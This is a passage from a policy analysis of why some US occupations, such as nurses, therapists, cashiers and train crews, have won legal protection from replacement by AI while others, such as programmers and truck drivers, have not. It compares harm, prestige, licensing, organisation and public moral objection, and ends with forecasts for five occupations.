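Programmers are highly exposed to AI, but no law specifically protects them from substitution, and there is no prominent campaign for one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put median annual pay for software developers at about $133,000 in May 2024, well above the figures for nurses and psychologists. High pay and education are therefore not enough to win protection.

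Programmers have no licence that could be extended to restrict AI. The national council that writes America's engineering exams introduced one for software engineering in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Plenty of software is dangerous when it fails, but regulators deal with that by checking the product. The FDA, for example, reviews the software in a medical device without requiring a licensed programmer to have written it. Good code written by an AI can easily be reviewed the same way.

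The economic argument for licensing programmers is also weak. Leland's case for licensing depended on clients who cannot judge quality, but most programmers work for companies that employ other programmers to review and test the code. Those employers also have reason to oppose licensing, as Stigler noted.

Fewer than one in twenty American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belongs to a union, although unionised technology workers at The New York Times struck for a week in November 2024. For years programmers could get a pay rise by changing employer, which gave them little reason to bargain together, and many hold shares in the companies that stand to profit from AI.

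Experienced programmers may still feel little need for a campaign, because they can use AI to do work they used to give to juniors, much as a law partner can do without associates. Judging by the payroll evidence, the main losers are young people who were never hired. They have no employer to strike against or colleagues to organise, and some will have moved into other work before a union could recruit them.

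### Laws for every employee

Programmers, like most other workers, are left with general employment law. In September 2026 Newsom signed several laws on AI at work that cover employees in nearly all occupations. Two of them, both sponsored by unions, deal with job loss.

Senate Bill 947, the law on automated discipline and dismissal, takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer that relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss an employee must tell the employee so in writing and, on request, describe the employee's data that the software used. If a human reviewer concludes that the software's output is wrong or incomplete, the employer may not use it. Once someone shows that an employer used software in the decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules.

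These are real gains over Senate Bill 7, the 2025 version that Newsom vetoed, but the law still leaves employers considerable leeway. As introduced, the bill required "independent verification" of the software's output (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). Under the final text, the reviewer may confirm a decision with the same data the software used (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If a call centre's software recommends dismissing an agent because her calls run too long, a manager can open the call log, see that the calls were long, and approve the dismissal. The penalty is $500 per violation, and a union contract can waive the law if it offers its own protection against management by algorithm.

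The larger limit is that the law concerns how an employer judges a worker, and replacement usually involves no such judgement. If executives close a call centre because a chatbot can take the calls, they have made the decision themselves without software scoring the agents, so there is nothing for the law to correct.

Senate Bill 951, the layoff-notice law, addresses replacement only by requiring employers to disclose it. An employer must head the notice "This notice is for a technology displacement" and list the number of jobs lost to automation, the tasks that software will take over and the type of system involved, according to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish quarterly totals, which should give researchers better figures than they have now if employers are candid about the cause of layoffs.

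The duty to send notice applies only to workplaces that have employed at least 75 people in the past year. An ordinary layoff triggers it only when 50 or more people lose their jobs within 30 days. Read literally, the rule would allow an employer to dismiss 49 people a month, or 588 a year, without sending a notice.

CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that legislators removed much stronger terms from the bill. An early version required 90 days' notice when automation displaced as few as 25 workers, and gave displaced workers at larger employers first claim on other jobs there. The last major term they removed required companies to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, with a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to do so.

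The duty to disclose hiring freezes would have matched the payroll evidence better than anything in the final law. American call centres lose between 30% and 45% of their staff each year, according to Contact Center Pipeline. At those rates, a centre with 1,000 agents could stop hiring, let software take the calls and have no more than 700 agents a year later without laying anyone off or having to give notice. California's employment department must instead report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 2028, and may include advice on whether employers should have to disclose hiring freezes.

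## Comparing the cases: harm, status, organisation and moral objection

Programmers have more prestige and far more pay than cashiers, and truck drivers can do much more damage than college instructors. Yet laws reserve some work for cashiers and college instructors, but not for programmers or truck drivers. One such pair can count against an explanation, but a fair test needs the same facts about every occupation, coded the same way. Licences, votes and prestige ratings are fairly easy to look up, but measuring moral objection requires a survey that separates it from doubts about how well a machine would work.

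### What Americans would refuse to automate

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School designed such a survey and published it in October 2025 as a working paper, *Performance or Principle*. They recruited 2,357 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person rated ten occupations from a list of 940 after reading the official O*NET title and description, according to *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a set of seminar slides by Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026). Participants first said whether AI, with its current abilities, should assist with the job's core tasks or take them over. They then answered again, imagining AI that outperformed people at the job for much less money.

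The share of occupations that a majority favoured automating rose from 30% (about 280) with current AI to 58% (about 550) with the imagined AI. The margin of error is around three percentage points either way, so the rise is real. For more than a quarter of all occupations, the public's resistance was about performance and went away when the researchers promised an AI that performed better.

Participants also answered seven questions about whether using AI in the job would be wrong no matter how well it worked, for example whether they would feel betrayed if they found out about it. Friis and Riley averaged the answers into a repugnance score from 1 to 7. They called an occupation morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval for its score was above 4, the neutral midpoint. About 12% of occupations met that test.

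*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, gives the clergy the highest score, 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), family therapists (5.64), the judges and hearing officers who settle disputes inside government agencies (5.62), and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored lowest, at 2.17. Funeral directors and artists were also in the protected 12%, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). People were ambivalent about nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* places cashiers in a "latent zone", where the public accepts automation but the technology is not yet ready.

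The totals are more reliable than any one occupation's score, because only about 25 people rated each occupation. If their answers had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the confidence interval would extend 0.7 points either side of the average, and an occupation would need an average above 4.7 to count as repugnant. One with a true average of 4.5 would usually be classed as ambivalent, so the 12% probably leaves out many milder objections. The percentages are also shares of occupations, not workers, so a tiny occupation counts as much as a huge one.

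A survey like this is better evidence of what legislators could do without annoying the public than of what they will do. Answering takes little effort, whereas legislators hear mostly from people who care enough to write, donate or turn up. Riley himself warns that accepting automation is easy in a thought experiment, and that people may feel differently when it starts happening. Illinois and Nevada banned AI therapy before the survey came out, so the survey cannot have influenced them, although it may have reflected an existing feeling.

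The two occupations with the highest scores show why public feeling may not lead to an AI law. The First Amendment leaves churches free to choose their own ministers, so a legislature could not easily require a human one. For childcare workers, states already mandate staffing by limiting how many children each adult in a nursery may look after.

People may also object to AI in one part of a job and welcome it in another. When Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of generative AI, one academic was happy to let it find the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture. The Illinois therapy law similarly allows AI to help with a therapist's notes but not to conduct the therapist's conversations. In the Harvard survey, about 94% supported AI as an assistant even at its current ability. That fits the popularity of human-decision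 rules, although the public also supports AI assistance in many jobs that have no such rule.

### Coding rules and the table

Anyone can repeat the comparison with seven rules.

- Harm is O*NET's rating, from 1 to 5, of how serious a mistake would usually be if the worker could not easily correct it. Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, an unofficial compilation, gives an average of 3.03 across 894 occupations and lists the 25 highest (4.50 and above) and the 25 lowest (1.77 and below). "Middle" means that an occupation is on neither list and has no separate figure there. The exact numbers are in O*NET's *Work Context* file.
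- Status is the average rating, from 1 to 9, that a sample of Americans gave the closest job title in 2012, as Smith and Son (2014) report in *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey*.
- Licence is "yes" if a person needs a licence or certificate under government rules to do the work.
- Organisation is high if an occupation meets two conditions. Its own union or association must have campaigned, bargained or taken legal action over the machine in question. Its members must also help to run the body that licenses them, or its union must cover most of the workers whom the employers would need during a strike. Meeting one condition counts as medium and meeting neither as low.
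- Moral objection is "refused", "mixed" or "accepted", from the examples that Friis and Riley singled out. A dash means that they singled out neither the occupation nor a close relative.
- Opponents are weak if no organised group is on record against the rule, moderate if one kind of group is, and strong if there are several kinds or if the employers of nearly the whole occupation acted together.
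- Protection is the strongest that the occupation has won anywhere in the United States, by law or contract.

| Occupation | Harm | Status | Licence | Organisation | Moral objection | Opponents | Strongest protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 4.97 (family doctors) | 7.6 | Yes | High | Mixed (sports medicine) | Moderate | Reserved work; a person must approve insurers' refusals |
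| College instructors | 1.61 (English) | 6.9 | No | High | – | Weak | A person must teach each course |
| Optometrists | Middle | 6.6 | Yes | High | – | Moderate | Ban on a rival eye test |
| Nurses | 4.85 (critical care) | 6.5 | Yes | High | – | Strong | Reserved work and titles; minimum numbers in California |
| Lawyers | Middle | 6.4 | Yes | High | – | Moderate | Reserved work; no delegating it to AI |
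| Therapists | 3.5 (counsellors) | 6.4 (psychologists), 5.3 (social workers) | Yes | High | Refused | Weak in Illinois, strong in California | Ban on AI therapy |
| Screenwriters | 1.57 (creative writers) | 6.3 (authors) | No | High | – | Strong | Pay and credit |
| Programmers | Middle | 6.0 | No | Low | – | Untested | None |
| Actors | Middle | 5.7 | No | High | – | Strong | Consent and pay |
| Translators | 3.6 | 5.5 | No | Low | – | Untested | None |
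| Freight train crews | Middle | 5.1 (conductors) | Yes | High | – | Strong | Two people per train |
| Illustrators | Middle | 4.7 (commercial artists) | No | Low | Refused (artists) | Strong | None |
| Truck drivers | Middle | 4.4 | Yes | Medium | – | Strong | None |
| Call-centre agents | Middle | 3.6 (complaint clerks) | No | Medium | Accepted (switchboard operators) | Strong | Customers' right to a person |
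| Cashiers | Middle | 3.4 | No | Medium | Accepted | Moderate | One staffed lane per three machines |
| Petrol attendants, New Jersey | Middle | 3.1 | No | Low | – | Weak | Ban on self-service |
| Arbitrators | Middle | No rating | No | Low | Refused (hearing officers) | Moderate | A person must decide |

The harm ratings come from workers' descriptions of their own jobs, which gives some very different occupations similar scores. Motorcycle mechanics score 4.61, the same as nuclear reactor operators and slightly more than neurologists. The mechanics' rating is understandable, since a badly fitted brake can kill, but few legislators would rank the three jobs that way.

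The ratings also cover only human mistakes. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to rate AI's mistakes instead. They had four language models rate the harm if AI failed at each of 2,087 work activities, from 1 (minor inefficiency) to 5 (injury or death), then asked 31 experts to rate a sample of 100. Where the models disagreed, experts in law, ethics and management gave an average risk of 2.86, against the models' 2.51. Where the models agreed, the same experts gave slightly lower ratings than the models. Professionals therefore don't always exaggerate danger, but they are more cautious than the models in doubtful cases, on which legislators are most likely to ask their advice. The method's weakness is that it uses AI to judge the risk of AI, and all four models date from 2024.

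The prestige ratings are rough too. Each of 1,001 people sorted up to 90 cards with job titles into nine boxes on a ladder of social standing, so most titles got only about 80 ratings. "Pharmacist" averaged 6.7 and "druggist", an older word for the same job, averaged 5.8. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points, the averages for two titles must differ by about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap between physicians and nurses is well above 0.6, while the gap between cashiers and complaint clerks is below it.

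### Five pairs

**Nurses and physicians** have similar harm scores, 4.85 for critical care nurses and 4.97 for family doctors, but physicians are more than a point ahead in prestige. Harm therefore predicts similar protection, and both are covered by the Californian clause that stops AI from doing licensed work by itself. However, the licence reserves more work for doctors, which gives them more control over decisions. Nurses have stronger protection for staffing numbers because of a ratio their union won decades ago. The comparison supports the view that status explains who controls decisions and organisation explains who keeps their jobs. The public's prestige ratings would not have predicted the title laws, though, since licensed practical nurses, who train for a much shorter time, have the same 6.5 rating as registered nurses.

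**Cashiers and truck drivers** are the pair that fits three of the four explanations worst. Harm, status and moral objection all predict that drivers would win protection and cashiers would lose. Truck drivers can do more harm and rank one point higher in prestige, and the public seems more reluctant to lose them. CBS News found Americans uneasy about AI driving their taxis, while Friis and Riley found cashiers among the jobs people were most willing to automate.

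Cashiers and truck drivers each had a well-known union that covered only part of the occupation, so the workers' strength alone does not distinguish the two cases. The rules differed in how much they would cost their opponents. Rhode Island's grocers can keep their machines and staff a few more lanes, but a truck with a compulsory driver saves its owner very little. Employers and technology companies therefore had good reason to fight much harder over trucks.

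The contrast is also smaller than it looks, because it depends on the decisions of a few governors. Truck drivers got four bills through two legislatures by huge majorities, while the cashiers' bills failed in California, Connecticut and Washington State. If Newsom or Polis had signed one of the drivers' bills, drivers would have stronger protection than cashiers.

Comparing **therapists and programmers** shows that prestige alone does not win legal protection. Programmers' prestige score of 6.0 is between those of psychologists and social workers, and they earn more than either. Therapists have a licence, strong state associations, clients who can come to serious harm and a public that objects to automating therapy. Programmers have no licence or campaign for protection. Because the two occupations differ in so many ways, this comparison cannot show which differences mattered.

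**Actors and illustrators** are easier to compare because neither group needs a licence and their work rarely injures anyone. The public objects to automating artists' work, so if moral objection won protection, illustrators should have it, but they have none of their own. Actors could stop production by striking together. They also have slightly more prestige, by one point, so status could explain the difference too, but evidence from other occupations makes that less likely. Translators have more prestige than train conductors and rate their own mistakes as far more serious than creative writers do, yet they have no protection. Train crews and screenwriters, who have strong unions, won rules.

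**Arbitrators** test the organisation explanation because they won protection that no arbitrators' group visibly asked for. The American Arbitration Association, which sells an AI arbitrator, opposed California's ban on arbitrators delegating decisions to AI. Moral objection fits the result well, because the public's moral objection score for hearing officers, who do similar work for the government, is almost as high as for family therapists. But hearing officers have power over people who did not choose them, whereas the parties to an arbitration have usually agreed to it in a contract. Harm also fits, since courts rarely correct a bad award. Legislators may also have given the clause little thought, since the association was its only opponent and they were passing dozens of AI bills that year.

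Organisation is the best explanation in these comparisons, but the explanation has to include the opponents' strength and how much they stand to lose from the rule. Across the whole table, all nine highly organised occupations won some protection, compared with four of the other eight. If protection had nothing to do with organisation, a split that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because five of the nine count as highly organised partly through their licensing boards, and a licence is already a form of protection. Without those five, the split is four out of four against four out of eight, which would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

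Harm is a worse predictor of legal protection, at least as O*NET measures it. Physicians and nurses score near the top of its scale and creative writers and English instructors near the bottom, yet all four occupations have won protection.

### Status and the form of protection

Sixteen of the occupations have a prestige rating. Of the eight rated highest, seven have won some protection, compared with five of the eight rated lowest. A gap at least this large in favour of the high-prestige group would occur by chance about 28% of the time, so prestige is a poor predictor of whether an occupation wins any protection.

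Status looks like a better guide to the kind of protection an occupation gets. Of the seven protected occupations in the top half by status, five (physicians, optometrists, nurses, lawyers and therapists) have rules that reserve the work or the decision for qualified people. None of the five in the bottom half does. Actors have rules on consent and pay, call-centre agents have a rule about reaching a person, and train crews, cashiers and petrol attendants have rules about how many people must be present. A split this neat would occur by chance less than 3% of the time.

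The result depends heavily on using the psychologists' rating for therapists, although social workers led the Illinois campaign. With the social workers' rating of 5.3, therapists drop into the bottom half and the probability of a split this favourable rises to about 25%. The grouping of the forms is also a judgement made after the results were known, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

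Licensing explains the same pattern more directly than prestige does. All five occupations with reserved work have a licensing system that their own members help to run. Truck drivers and train conductors need government permission too, but the state or the employer controls it. Public esteem may have helped doctors and lawyers win their licences long ago, and may still help them keep those licences broad, but legislators in 2026 were mostly extending rules that already existed.

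Whether people own the business or work for it may matter as much. Doctors and lawyers often own their practices, so they profit if software does more of the work under their control, and they have little reason to ask for a minimum number of doctors or lawyers. Cashiers, train crews and nurses are employees who gain nothing from a smaller workforce, and all three have rules on staffing numbers. Nurses are a useful case because their prestige matches that of lawyers but their most valuable protection resembles that of train crews. If this is right, the lowest-status occupations have sometimes won rules that save jobs better than those of the highest-status occupations, which have won control over machines that could still shrink their workforce.

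### Weak points of the comparison

Seventeen occupations are too few to separate four explanations that overlap. The nine highly organised occupations have an average prestige of 6.4, compared with 4.4 for the others that have ratings. Hout, Smith and Marsden (2015), in *Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes*, found that education and earnings account for about 70% of the variation in prestige. People with more education and money also find it easier to run an association. Moral objection overlaps with status too, because the occupations that the Harvard participants wanted to protect tend to pay more.

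The occupations were also chosen because they were in the news, and an occupation usually makes the news by winning protection or by publicly losing a fight for it. Hundreds of others have neither a law nor a campaign. Including them would add many more cases like programmers, and might make organisation look like a stronger or weaker explanation. Medical coders, insurance underwriters and bank tellers all do work that AI can do, and it would be useful to know whether any of their associations asked for help.

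The table records each occupation's best result in any state, which favours occupations that try in many states. An occupation with a 5% chance in each state has a 64% chance of at least one win if it tries in twenty. Therapists and nurses have associations almost everywhere, so part of their success may come from the number of attempts. A single state's law is also a limited win. Rhode Island has about 0.3% of the American population, but the table counts protection for its cashiers the same as protection for train crews nationwide.

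The codes for organisation and opponents also involve judgement, and a coder who knows which campaigns won will tend to rate the winners as stronger. Two people who have not read the results should code the campaigns separately and then compare their answers.

Most of the laws are very new, and some have not yet taken effect. Courts have not yet ruled on the therapy bans, and Congress could override some state laws. A table made in 2030 may look quite different, especially if it records what happened to jobs as well as the laws themselves.

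### A study that would do better

The event-history method that Carollo and colleagues used to study a century and a half of licensing would work well for AI laws. The data would include occupations that never got a law protecting them from AI, which would remove the bias towards famous cases.

The 539 occupations with census codes and prestige scores would make a good list. With fifty states and the six years from 2023 to 2028, the study would have up to 161,700 rows, one for each occupation in each state and year. For each row, the model estimates the chance *h* that protection arrives that year, given that it has not arrived already:

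log[*h* / (1 − *h*)] = *a* + *b*₁ Harm + *b*₂ Status + *b*₃ Organisation + *b*₄ Moral objection + *b*₅ Opponents + *c* Other factors

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of getting a law. Each *b* is the effect of one explanation with the others held constant, and *a* can change from year to year as interest in AI grows. If *b*₃ were 0.7, an extra point of organisation would roughly double the odds. The other factors should include the governor's party, laws in neighbouring states and how much of the occupation's work AI can do.

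The researcher should use measures of harm and status from before ChatGPT, so that the campaigns cannot have changed the scores. The 2012 prestige ratings meet that condition. The researcher should measure organisation separately for each state, with a measure such as the share of workers in the union, the association's lobbying spending, or whether a state association exists. Opponents' lobbying should be measured by state too.

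Comparing the same occupation in different states isolates the effect of organisation, as it did in the licensing study. But it cannot show the effects of harm, prestige or moral objection, which hardly vary within an occupation. The researcher would have to run the model both within and between occupations, and acknowledge that the comparison between occupations is weaker.

The comparison would be better if it separated three outcomes: whether anyone filed a bill, whether the legislature passed it and whether the governor signed it. Programmers would then fail at the first stage and truck drivers at the third, and different explanations may matter at each stage. For example, harm might get a bill filed, while the strength of its opponents might decide whether the governor signs it.

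Counting every row as independent would overstate the study's statistical power, because one law can protect dozens of occupations at once, as California's did for licensed health workers. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per factor, so a model with eight factors needs about eighty separate laws. There may not be that many until 2028 or so.

### Forecasts for five occupations

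If organisation, opponents and existing licences matter most, they should help predict what happens to occupations that have not yet had a big fight over AI. The forecasts below cover laws passed, or rules in force, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028. The percentages are judgements, because no one has estimated the model above.

| Occupation | Harm | Status | Forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
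| Pharmacists | 4.83 | 6.7 | At least two states pass laws that stop AI from independently doing pharmacists' licensed work | 65% |
| Accountants | Middle | 5.7 | No state passes a law requiring a person to prepare or review individuals' tax returns | 90% |
| Court interpreters | 3.6 | 5.5 (translators) | At least one state passes a law or court rule that lets software replace an interpreter at some hearings | 60% |
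| Radiologists | Middle | 7.6 (physicians) | The federal rule that a qualified physician must interpret mammograms stays in force throughout | 90% |
| Journalists | Middle | 5.5 | No state passes a law requiring a person to review AI-written news before publication | 85% |

Readers can score the five forecasts in January 2029 using the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. If all five forecasts come true, the score will be 0.065.

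Like nurses, pharmacists do dangerous work, hold a licence and have high prestige, and most work for large employers. California's 2026 law on clinical judgement, Assembly Bill 1979, gives other states a model that covers many licensed professions at once. Hospitals stopped opposing it after legislators softened it. Utah's experiment with AI prescription renewals also makes the pharmacist's check more valuable, because the pharmacist may be the only person who looks at a renewal. A required minimum number of pharmacists per shop is much less likely, because the pharmacy chains would pay for it and have long wanted looser limits on how many technicians each pharmacist may supervise.

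The forecast for accountants tests whether public unease can produce a law without a campaign. CBS News found that people were uncomfortable with AI doing their taxes. But in most states anyone may prepare tax returns for money, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the IRS had no power to license preparers. Millions of people already use tax software, whose makers would fight any new rule. Certified public accountants have less to worry about, because only they may sign the audits that investors and lenders rely on. They also own the firms that are buying AI. Since 2025 many states have made their licence easier to get, mainly because too few people were entering the profession.

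Court interpreters have less protection than their licence-like certificates suggest. Federal law has required certified or otherwise qualified interpreters in federal courts since 1978, but state courts set most of their own rules and also pay the interpreters, so they help decide whether the service they buy needs a human. In 2025 Wisconsin legislators introduced a bill to let courts use machine translation instead of interpreters. Courts would most likely start with short, low-stakes hearings, such as scheduling and traffic cases, where they struggle to find anyone who speaks a rare language. Harm should matter more at a criminal trial, since a mistranslated answer can send someone to prison. No state is likely to let software alone interpret a witness's evidence in a felony trial before 2029.

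Radiologists already have a rule that protects their work, and keeping a rule is easier than winning one, as the train crews and the Californian truck drivers discovered. A 1992 federal law on the quality of mammograms requires a qualified physician to interpret each one. AI may well become better than radiologists at this, and may already be. If safety were the only reason for the rule, evidence that AI was better should lead regulators to relax it fairly quickly. The 90% forecast is based on the assumption that a licensed profession with a powerful association can delay them for at least two years. The rule would not stop a hospital from giving each radiologist many more scans to read, so the forecast could come true while the number of radiologists fell.

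American journalists cannot rely on a licence, because the First Amendment would not allow the government to decide who may report the news. Italian journalists have a professional order and the protection of Article 13, so the same job can have very different safeguards under different legal traditions. In early 2026 New York legislators introduced the FAIR News Act, which proposed labels on AI-written news and human review before publication. Publishers, many of which want to use AI, could challenge such a law as interference with their editorial choices. A union contract avoids the constitutional problem, because a publisher can agree to terms that the state could not impose. Newsrooms with strong unions are therefore more likely to win human review through bargaining, as screenwriters won protection for their credits, but freelance reporters will probably have no such protection.
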